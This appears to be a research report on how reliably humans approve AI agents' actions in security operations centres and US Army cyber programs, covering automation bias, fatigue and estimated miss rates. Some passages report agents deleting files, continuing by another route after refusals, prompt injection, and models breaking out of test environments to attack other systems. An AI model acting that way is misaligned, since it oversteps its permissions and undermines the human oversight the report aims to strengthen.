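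So the policy arrangement as a whole gave weaker protection in this experiment, for unclear reasons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the policy group received fewer requests than the group that approved everything. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already done the careful part, but the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so approvers' confidence may be a poor guide to how much they are stopping.

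Conditions at a real gate would differ in ways that probably matter more. The session took about 11 minutes, no attacker was involved, and participants' own money and data were never at risk. Real consequences could make people more careful. Overreach also made up seven of the 18 actions (39%). If harmful proposals were much rarer, the prevalence effect suggests that people would approve a larger share of them. The experiment measured how often people approve an AI system's overreach, but Yan had no group that judged the same actions when a person proposed them, so it doesn't show whether participants would have been stricter with a colleague.

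### When the requests keep coming

Programmers who use AI agents have had more practice at approving AI actions than almost anyone else. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex write software by editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer, and they often ask for permission first. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

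Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said a three-hour deadline had made it impossible to read anything.

People may overstate their care in a survey, so the true figures could be worse. But of the 107 respondents, 77% also said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, fatigue would mostly affect routine requests, and the danger would lie in a harmful action that looks routine.

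Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how often users make mistakes. A perfect reviewer would approve 93% if 7% of the requests were harmful, but someone who never read the requests and refused a few by accident could have the same rate.

Reports of damage give a better idea of how approval fails. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a home directory. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm. The researchers judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of the 290.

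In 80 of those 105, the action ran without a real check, often because the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. This differs from misjudging a request, because the check was no longer in place. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Users can face hundreds of requests in a session, so it is understandable that some turn them off.

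In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. A typical request shows the command the agent wants to run but not what it will do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like an ordinary installation step, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the file. A SOC approver who sees "isolate host 14" without a list of the services that depend on that host has a similar problem.

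The 290 reports can't provide a failure rate because people post about deleted files, not about requests they read properly and refused. Zhong and colleagues also found that failures in the model or its surrounding software contributed to more of the reported incidents than failures in user review did, so a better reviewer would have prevented only some of the damage.

### Automation bias in experts and crowd workers

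Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the software fails to flag. The report's main example for AI is a randomized experiment with 2,784 people from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025).

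Participants were online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. About half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to reject it.

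Participants who had to enter a figure corrected the supposed AI less often, but they also rejected fewer of its correct suggestions. Bengio and colleagues present the first result as a case of people letting errors through to save effort, which is accurate but incomplete. These participants' overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the study's fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before rejecting a suggestion, much as rare targets do, without making them worse at telling right from wrong. At an approval gate, that would mean more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals.

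People who viewed AI more favorably missed more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did seeing three wrong suggestions at the start. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. An approver might likewise notice a malformed address in a proposal but miss that the address belongs to a supplier's payment system.

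Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show that the suggestions made anyone's judgment worse. Two smaller studies with experts included such a comparison. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked and labeled passages, some of them with help from software. Experts checked the software's suggestions fairly well, and the median expert accepted a wrong label only 17% of the time. But they searched less for passages where the software had suggested nothing, marking a median of 58% of them, compared with 74% for experts who worked alone.

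In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts gave their own estimate of whether a measurement lay above or below 25% and then saw advice from an AI system. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI system's side of 25% 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that an expert with the right answer gives it up for bad advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

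The evidence is less worrying when experts do familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in whether, say, a criminal would reoffend. The few that found it among experts doing matching tasks found much weaker evidence. (The review's subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

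Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care about a task do the minimum and accept the software's output. That is plausible, but the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty. Most of the studies that found a bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact. Comparing separate studies can't show whether expertise, motivation or an easier task explains the different results.

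An analyst who approves containment on a familiar network is more like these experts than like Yan's volunteers, so there is reason to expect fewer careless approvals. Some could still occur, since the pathologists' task was also close to their own field. Analysts at an outside SOC know the network less well, so they resemble the experts less. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI more when a case is ambiguous or involves a lot of data, and both are often true of containment decisions.

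Expertise can also erode. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI three months after AI support was introduced. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected the same in SOCs and compared it to people losing the ability to read maps. If that is right, the approvers now best able to catch a bad proposal may get worse at it after a few years of working with the system, and new staff may never learn to.

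### A fluent reason and a default of "yes"

An analyst who receives an alert has to find out what happened and decide what to do, whereas an AI agent's proposal already includes both answers and a well-written reason, so the approver only has to agree.

One of the SOC managers in Thurner and colleagues' study had used an LLM that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. If an agent made the same mistake and proposed isolating the backup server, its explanation could be accurate in every detail and still lead to the wrong action. Checking those details wouldn't reveal the error, because the explanation would leave out the backup schedule.

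The same explanation could help an approver who knows the schedule to recognize the transfers immediately, which an alert labeled only "Suspected Botnet" would not do. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, some studies found that showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer, while others found that it only added to their mental workload. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

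The two experiments with the clearest numbers don't settle the question, because neither tested the effect of a persuasive argument. Yan deliberately described each action in neutral terms without recommending approval, and Beck and colleagues showed a figure with no argument for it. The 40% approval rate came from plain requests. A fluent argument might raise that rate, or it might give people something specific to object to.

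Besides disguising their software, as the Target intruders did, attackers might also influence the explanation that the approver reads. AI agents read logs, emails and files, and an attacker can hide text in them that the agent treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it played a part in 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Approving a proposal without much thought also changes the network, whereas dismissing an alert that way leaves it as it was. Most proposals from a good agent will be correct, so approving is usually right as well as quick. Refusing takes more effort because the approver may have to justify the decision and find another way to stop an attack that could be spreading in the meantime. Some software makes approval even easier. One Codex request in Zhong and colleagues' paper lets the user approve a command and not be asked about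 that kind of command again, so a single answer can remove later checks.

An agent may also keep pursuing its goal after a refusal. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits that had led to the refusals. In a SOC, an agent that can't get permission to isolate a server might propose disabling the accounts that use it. Each proposal could look reasonable by itself, so the approver would have to recognize that the second would cause much the same disruption as the first.

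## Who will approve AI agents in military networks, and how do they differ from SOC analysts?

The US Army already runs AI agents in its own network, and a mix of service members and civilians oversees them. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks, created a team called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. The team started with nearly a dozen people under a colonel (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The first agents did narrow jobs such as data engineering. By October, the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, modeled on the human units that hunt for intruders in military networks.

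### What review means at Task Force Lexington

At US Army Cyber Command, new agents practice in an isolated test environment before they work in the real network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that all of their work had a human in the loop. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

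The public accounts describe looser oversight than approval of each action before it runs. Ceder writes that personnel watch the agents perform routine tasks and that each team of agents checks in with the human team daily. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that staff review an agent's output before giving it the next assignment. This review works well for an analysis, which can be corrected afterwards. But if the agent disabled an account along the way, the reviewer learns of it only after the user has lost access. The task force may require separate approval for such changes, though neither account mentions it.

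The agents' speed also makes thorough review difficult. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. Even if a reviewer could check that work in a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, the review would take more than 12 days, about six times as long as the agent took. Eubank presumably chose an impressive example, but a small staff with several agents this fast could check only samples or summaries.

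Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is encouraging, but the claim is only reliable if staff notice when one does. The command plans to loosen the agents' restrictions as they improve, and it will decide how much review to remove based partly on what its reviewers have recorded. If they miss some harmful actions, the agents will look safer than they are. Still, requiring a board to make this decision openly is safer than the gradual, unnoticed loss of checking that one SOC manager predicted.

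### Automatic defense in Project Griffin

Project Griffin, an Army pilot program, is closer to the automated containment that SOCs use. The Army wants agents that read data from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions through existing products such as Microsoft Defender. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

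According to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), the Army's August request for bids requires that administrators be able to adjust the "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly the system responds. They also need a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, an undo function, and an audit trail of every action.

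Most of these controls suit a person on the loop. A kill switch helps only if someone recognizes a harmful action while it is still pending, and undoing an action doesn't recover lost time. The audit trail may be the most useful control for research. If it also records who approved each action and which actions staff later reversed, the Army could estimate its rate of wrongful approvals, a figure that no SOC appears to have published.

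In October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the pilot has a combined value of $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with Crogl, the vendor that commissioned one of the surveys of ignored alerts.

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. One of these, an OpenAI model, attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face. Human approval is meant to stop agents from taking unassigned actions like these.

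Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called the Hugging Face attack a reality check and warned that adversaries could attack the Army's own agents. The Army has also studied how to lure and manipulate hostile AI agents, in an April exercise, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Approvers in Project Griffin may therefore face harmful proposals that a hostile government has provoked and made to look routine.

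### An attack agent that can't ask permission

Army Cyber Command is also planning agents for attack, in a program called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that documents for potential contractors describe the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would move through a network by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely, or deleting them.

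*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies submitted 65 white papers for the program, five companies presented their ideas in early October, and the Army and a partner organization picked one bid on October 8. The contract was still to come. Slides from June gave an approximate prototype date of November 23, but that date was based on about six months of work, so a delay seems likely.

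A public web page for the program states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The leaked documents also describe "predefined triggers" that the Army could set for what and where to attack, and require the software to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior", according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's report. Army Cyber Command didn't answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

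Approving each action would often be impossible, because the agents are supposed to work even on systems with no outside connection, where they can't ask for permission, and to stay hidden by reporting back as little as they can. Someone would instead have to approve the mission and its triggers beforehand, much as a SOC approves a playbook. But a SOC can test a playbook on its own machines, while whoever approves a mission might not know about all the devices the agent will find. In an example from the June slides, the ECHOTRIBBLE software starts on one laptop, looks for nearby devices and builds a tailored copy of itself for each kind it finds, such as a tablet or a desktop computer.

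Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that an adversary might control its attacks through the computers of a US water utility, and that an agent pursuing the adversary might shut the utility down in the process. Someone could approve the right target and still cause this damage. Error rates for people who approve one action at a time are a poor guide to how often that would happen.

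### Budgets and the weapons directive

US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across the Army and the other armed services, asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). These requests don't show how much would go to agents or to the people who check them. One official told Matishak that everyone in the command was doing their own "home brew" projects. If so, approval procedures probably differ between units.

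The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Griffin's defensive agents and ECHOTRIBBLE's offensive ones therefore wouldn't have to meet its requirements, although the laws of war still apply to military cyber operations.

That could change because a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The article appeared on July 24, so the deadline was October 22 at the latest. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update or whether it covers cyber tools.

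Adding cyber tools to the directive wouldn't necessarily require a person to approve an agent's actions. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive doesn't require a person to be in constant control of a weapon. For now, commanders decide which of an agent's actions need approval.

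### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether military staff would check AI advice more carefully than civilians do. It tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The researchers invited all 529 cadets in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of extra credit. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets classified ten aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds each.

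In most rounds, the cadets then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the cadets read that it either had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds, the cadets got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

For comparison, the researchers used 702 people from an identical survey they had run in nine countries in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

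| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows differ because the 3.9% and 9.0% seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the chance of following wrong advice was about twice those shares. Kahn and colleagues estimated that chance with a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The model's coefficient for cadets was −0.937, which means their odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of the comparison group. The 95% interval for that ratio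 runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the cadets' advantage could be large or fairly modest.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their results give this explanation only limited support. Cadets scored much higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), but neither the index nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice.

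The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The comparison group scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would give with two possible answers. People who are guessing lose little by accepting advice, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, which didn't predict these errors, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

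The groups differed in other ways too. The comparison group came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That may be true of the task, but people's willingness to accept an AI system's answer could have changed since 2022.

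The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a person. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. It usually would be in real life, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others. A high confidence score beside an AI agent's harmful proposal could mislead an approver in the same way.

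Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct AI advice in 44% of the easier rounds, about the same as the comparison group's 45%. But the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so the 44% probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI system agreed. Otherwise, if the advice was right in half of the rounds, cadets would have rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The experiment therefore can't show how often military staff would refuse a correct action.

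Several features of the experiment probably made mistakes less likely than at a real approval gate. Cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an approver usually sees the agent's proposal first. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for much fatigue. Half of the advice was wrong, which gave cadets good reason to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the software was consistently accurate. A good agent would rarely be wrong, so approvers would have less reason to stay alert.

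The experiment also covered only mistakes that an AI system suggested, not problems it failed to report. Task Force Lexington's reviewers could face both, since an agent hunting for intruders may propose a harmful action or fail to report an attack.

### What else could change the miss rate?

Research on working cyber staff in the US military covers related subjects but not approval of AI agents. The Army Research Laboratory studied triage with 30 professional analysts, and Josiah Dykstra and Celeste Lyn Paul surveyed stress in US cyber operations in 2018. Neither study measured how often people approve an agent's harmful proposals, so the likely effects below are mostly predictions from civilian evidence.

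| Difference from a typical SOC | Likely effect on the miss rate at a gate | Military evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More training with AI | Lower | West Point experiment, cause unclear |
| Stronger personal accountability | Lower, with more wrongful refusals | No measurement |
| Rank | Could go either way | No measurement |
| Long shifts | Higher | Survey of stress, not of errors |
| Faster tempo in a conflict | Higher | War games, no published error rates |
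| Secrecy | Higher | No measurement |

The Pentagon is making AI a "fundamental requirement" of its cybersecurity staff training, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). That should help approvers understand how agents fail, but a general AI course can't teach them which services depend on a particular server. These dependencies are hard to learn on the Army's networks. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army) mentions a mixture of different networks, old systems and uneven modernization. An approver responsible for many of these networks may know each one no better than an outside SOC knows its customers' systems.

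**Accountability.** Eubank said in August that people were responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). A soldier who approves a harmful action may face more serious consequences than a SOC analyst, so they probably have more reason to check it first.

Fear of blame might make people cautious without making them more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the results are the same. At a gate, an approver worried about blame would refuse more proposals, which would stop more harmful actions but also leave more attackers connected. In triage, though, the passive choice is to dismiss the alert, so the same worry could cause analysts to miss more attacks. Compared with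 a SOC, a military unit could therefore have a lower miss rate at the gate and a higher one in triage.

**Rank.** A junior operator may hesitate to refuse an action by an agent that a board of senior officers has cleared for the task. A senior officer would find it easier to refuse but may know the logs less well. How the command describes its agents might encourage scrutiny. Eubank said that staff treat each agent like a human operator with only basic skills, and people expect to correct a trainee's work. This could change as the agents take on more advanced roles.

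**Shift length.** Fatigue would probably make approvers miss more, as it would in a SOC. Dykstra and Paul's survey covered fatigue, frustration and mental workload, which are plausible causes of mistakes, but it didn't measure how many mistakes people make. The Army doesn't appear to have published how long its agents' reviewers work at a stretch, so it's unclear whether they are more tired than SOC analysts, many of whom also work nights.

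Military staff may at times face far greater pressure than most SOCs ever do. In one Army war game, set in 2027, an adversary used AI to attack US military networks repeatedly, adapting to the defenses arguably faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense quotes a comment on the exercise that in a conflict there might be "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Commanders might then tell approvers to accept more mistaken containment to stop more attacks. Wrongful approvals would rise because of policy rather than carelessness. Kahn and colleagues likewise hold that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies, the organization has made the error, even if every operator follows the rules.

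Stress can also lead people to reject a machine's correct output. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A fast tempo could therefore also increase wrongful refusals, particularly if approvers already believe they are under attack and an agent recommends waiting.

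**Secrecy.** A SOC analyst who doesn't recognize a server can usually ask its owner. In a military network, the owner may be a unit whose work the approver isn't cleared to know about. If an agent proposed isolating a server that supports a secret operation, the approver couldn't tell from the proposal that doing so would cause harm. Secrecy also makes it harder for units to learn from one another's mistakes. However, it makes it harder for attackers to design a proposal that looks routine, because they know less about the defenders' rules and procedures.

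## What do the measured miss rates predict for a gate on AI agents?

Nobody appears to have published a miss rate for operators who approve the actions of AI agents in military networks, so a forecast has to use one from another task. Alert triage is the natural choice because analysts can make similar errors. An analyst who dismisses a real alert, like an operator who approves a harmful action, lets through something they should have stopped. Escalating a harmless alert corresponds to refusing a correct action.

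The match is imperfect because an unsure reviewer has different options in the two jobs. Roden and Layman call escalating a false alarm "the safe option", since it only takes up the time someone spends investigating. A junior analyst can pass a doubtful alert to a senior colleague, but an operator who refuses a doubtful proposal stops the agent's work, which slows the mission and may leave an attacker connected. Fear of blame could push operators to refuse anyway, but commanders will probably notice a slow mission sooner than a wrongful approval.

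This difference may make a miss rate from triage too optimistic for a gate, unless harmful proposals are easier to recognize than the alarms in the login experiment were. In that experiment, the group with 86% false alarms missed 31% of the real alarms on average and, judging by its averages, escalated about 23% of the false ones. An agent would be of little use if its operator refused 23% of its correct actions. In Yan's experiment, the participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused only about 6% of the necessary ones. If the login group had cut its needless escalations to 6% only by demanding more evidence, signal detection theory predicts that it would have missed about 63% of the real alarms.

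### Two formulas

The average number of harmful actions that a reviewer approves is

expected wrongful approvals = requests × base rate of harmful proposals × miss rate

With 1,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and a miss rate of 0.2, that is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2.

A commander may care more about whether anything harmful gets through at all. If *m* is the miss rate and *k* the number of harmful proposals, and if each decision is independent of the others, then

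chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

A reviewer with a miss rate of 0.2 stops each harmful proposal 80% of the time, but stops ten in a row only 11% of the time (0.8^10), so at least one gets through 89% of the time. To keep the chance of any getting through below 10%, the reviewer could miss only about 1% of harmful proposals.

### Shared habits

The first formula holds however the misses are distributed. The second holds only if reviewers are no more likely to miss a harmful proposal after they or a colleague have missed another. That is unlikely to be true, partly because some people miss far more than others. In Roden and Layman's study, individual sensitivity in the group with 50% false alarms had a standard deviation of 0.19, while chance alone would have produced about 0.08.

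Suppose half of a unit's operators miss 5% of harmful proposals and the other half miss 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but a careful operator who reviews ten harmful proposals stops all of them about 60% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 69% across the unit, compared with 89% if every operator missed 20%.

Habits that a whole team shares have a larger effect. Analysts at the Eindhoven SOC expected one type of rule to produce only false positives, and operators might come to think of one type of proposal in the same way. In the extreme case, all ten harmful proposals are of the same type, and there is a 20% chance that the operators consider it routine and approve all ten. Otherwise they approve none. If the decisions were independent, the chance of approving all ten would be about one in ten million. The independence formula therefore overstates the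 chance of at least one mistake and badly understates the chance of many mistakes at once.

Moosmann and colleagues' exercise is too small to show how strongly real analysts' mistakes cluster. Three of the 12 analysts gave seven of the 12 wrong or missing answers, about what chance would produce, and no analyst missed both real attacks.

There is better evidence that reviewers' habits drift in the same direction over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers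 weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

Some of the extra approvals may have been correct, because the agents received updates during the study and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code. If, as an extreme case, the code didn't improve and reviewers dropped valid and needless objections in equal proportion, someone who caught 80% of the flaws at first would catch only 40% by the end. In the study, only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, and 28% became less approving.

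### A shift of 1,000 requests

The table below illustrates the case of one operator who receives 1,000 requests in a shift, ten of them harmful. Both numbers are invented, so the table is not a forecast. The miss rates come from three studies and are rounded to one decimal place. The hours show how long the review would take at each study's pace.

| Source of the miss rate | Measured | Used here | Hours of review | Harmful actions approved | Chance of at least one, if independent |
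|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosmann and colleagues, SOC analysts | 21% | 0.2 | 83 | 2 | 89% |
| Roden and Layman, 50% false alarms | 22% | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 89% |
| Roden and Layman, 86% false alarms | 31% | 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 97% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40% | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 99% |

The first row, which counts one unanswered case as a miss, is especially uncertain. If the doubtful Windows case in that exercise was a real problem, the analysts missed 39%, and the row would be similar to Yan's.

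The time needed for review matters as much as the miss rates. The login volunteers with 86% false alarms took about 21 seconds per alarm, so 1,000 requests at their pace would take about six hours without a break. The SOC analysts had about five minutes per case, which would bring the total to 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. One operator reviewing all 1,000 requests in a single eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each, enough to read a short request but rarely enough to find out which services depend on a server. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision and missed the most, though they were also judging different things from the other two groups.

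Six hours of review is also much longer than any of these tests. The login volunteers in the 86% group finished in about 19 minutes on average, so their miss rate applies at best to the start of a shift. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that the performance of trained, motivated analysts can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. In 20 minutes, an operator who takes 21 seconds per request would have handled only 57 of the 1,000 requests.

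That finding comes from a US Air Force-sponsored study in which 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watched for three memorized network addresses and for spikes on a traffic graph. Guidetti and colleagues consider this task much simpler than real network defense. The sessions lasted only 40 minutes, while active-duty cyber defenders in a survey they cite worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks. Nobody knows how much further performance would fall over a day that long.

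Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that a tired reviewer may become worse at telling targets from harmless items, demand more evidence before reporting a target, or both. In the second case, the reviewer would approve more proposals of every kind, including more that should be refused. The gate might still seem to be working better, because there would be fewer wrongful refusals.

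### The nearest measurement is much worse

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing a gate on AI agents than any of these studies. Its 1,053 paid testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86%. At that rate, between eight and nine of the ten harmful actions in the shift above would get through.

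Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may reflect who was still being tested, since people who click through requests quickly would reach 50 sooner. But if 5% is roughly right for a long session, an operator with 1,000 requests would spend nearly the whole shift at that refusal rate.

There are good reasons not to apply the 86% directly to the military. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own systems were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands, and they presumably wanted to get on with the coding task. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how badly people did.

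*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev, gives a rough idea of how people perform when they know they are looking for threats. In it, a developer reports the results of about 40,000 plays of an online game about approving an agent's commands. The players chose to take part, and the developer concedes that some commands were ambiguous. Still, the players' miss rate of one in three is close to the login volunteers' rate and far below the 86% miss rate of Anthropic's testers.

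Perhaps the miss rate is 0.3 for people who expect an attack and 0.86 for people whom approval requests interrupt. A military operator whose main job is reviewing agents would start the shift more like the first group. But people whose job is to look for threats can still miss them. Airport baggage screeners have had miss rates as high as 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

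### If harmful proposals are rarer

In the studies behind the table, people should have flagged between 14% and 50% of the items. A good agent might propose something harmful in 0.1% of its requests or less. The prevalence effect suggests that operators would miss a larger share of those harmful requests than people missed in the studies.

We can estimate how much larger from two experiments. In the mammography experiment, radiologists' miss rate rose from 12% to 30% when cancer was rare, which corresponds to a threshold about 0.65 standard deviations stricter. In the luggage search experiment, the rise from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. Applying these shifts to the miss rates from the table gives the following.

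| Miss rate in the table | With the radiologists' shift | With the luggage searchers' shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

These are rough guesses. The 0.3 comes from a group in which only 14% of alarms were real, so it may already include part of the shift. Adding this effect to the earlier calculation about operators who avoid refusing would also be a mistake, because both involve the same threshold, and an operator who already refuses very little has less room to make it stricter.

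Caruso and colleagues found few studies with targets in less than 1% of images, so we can't be confident about what happens when targets are much rarer. They also warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

Feedback at a gate might even help. An operator who wrongly approves the isolation of a busy server may hear complaints within minutes, and those complaints would probably make the operator refuse more requests. Feedback wouldn't help with harm that nobody complains about, such as an agent copying data somewhere it doesn't belong.

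An agent that rarely proposes harmful actions still protects the network more than a somewhat better reviewer does. If only one of the 1,000 requests were harmful instead of ten, the operator would approve at most one harmful action, even at a miss rate of 100%. At a miss rate of 65%, the expected number would be 0.65, compared with two for a reviewer who faced ten harmful requests and missed only 20%.

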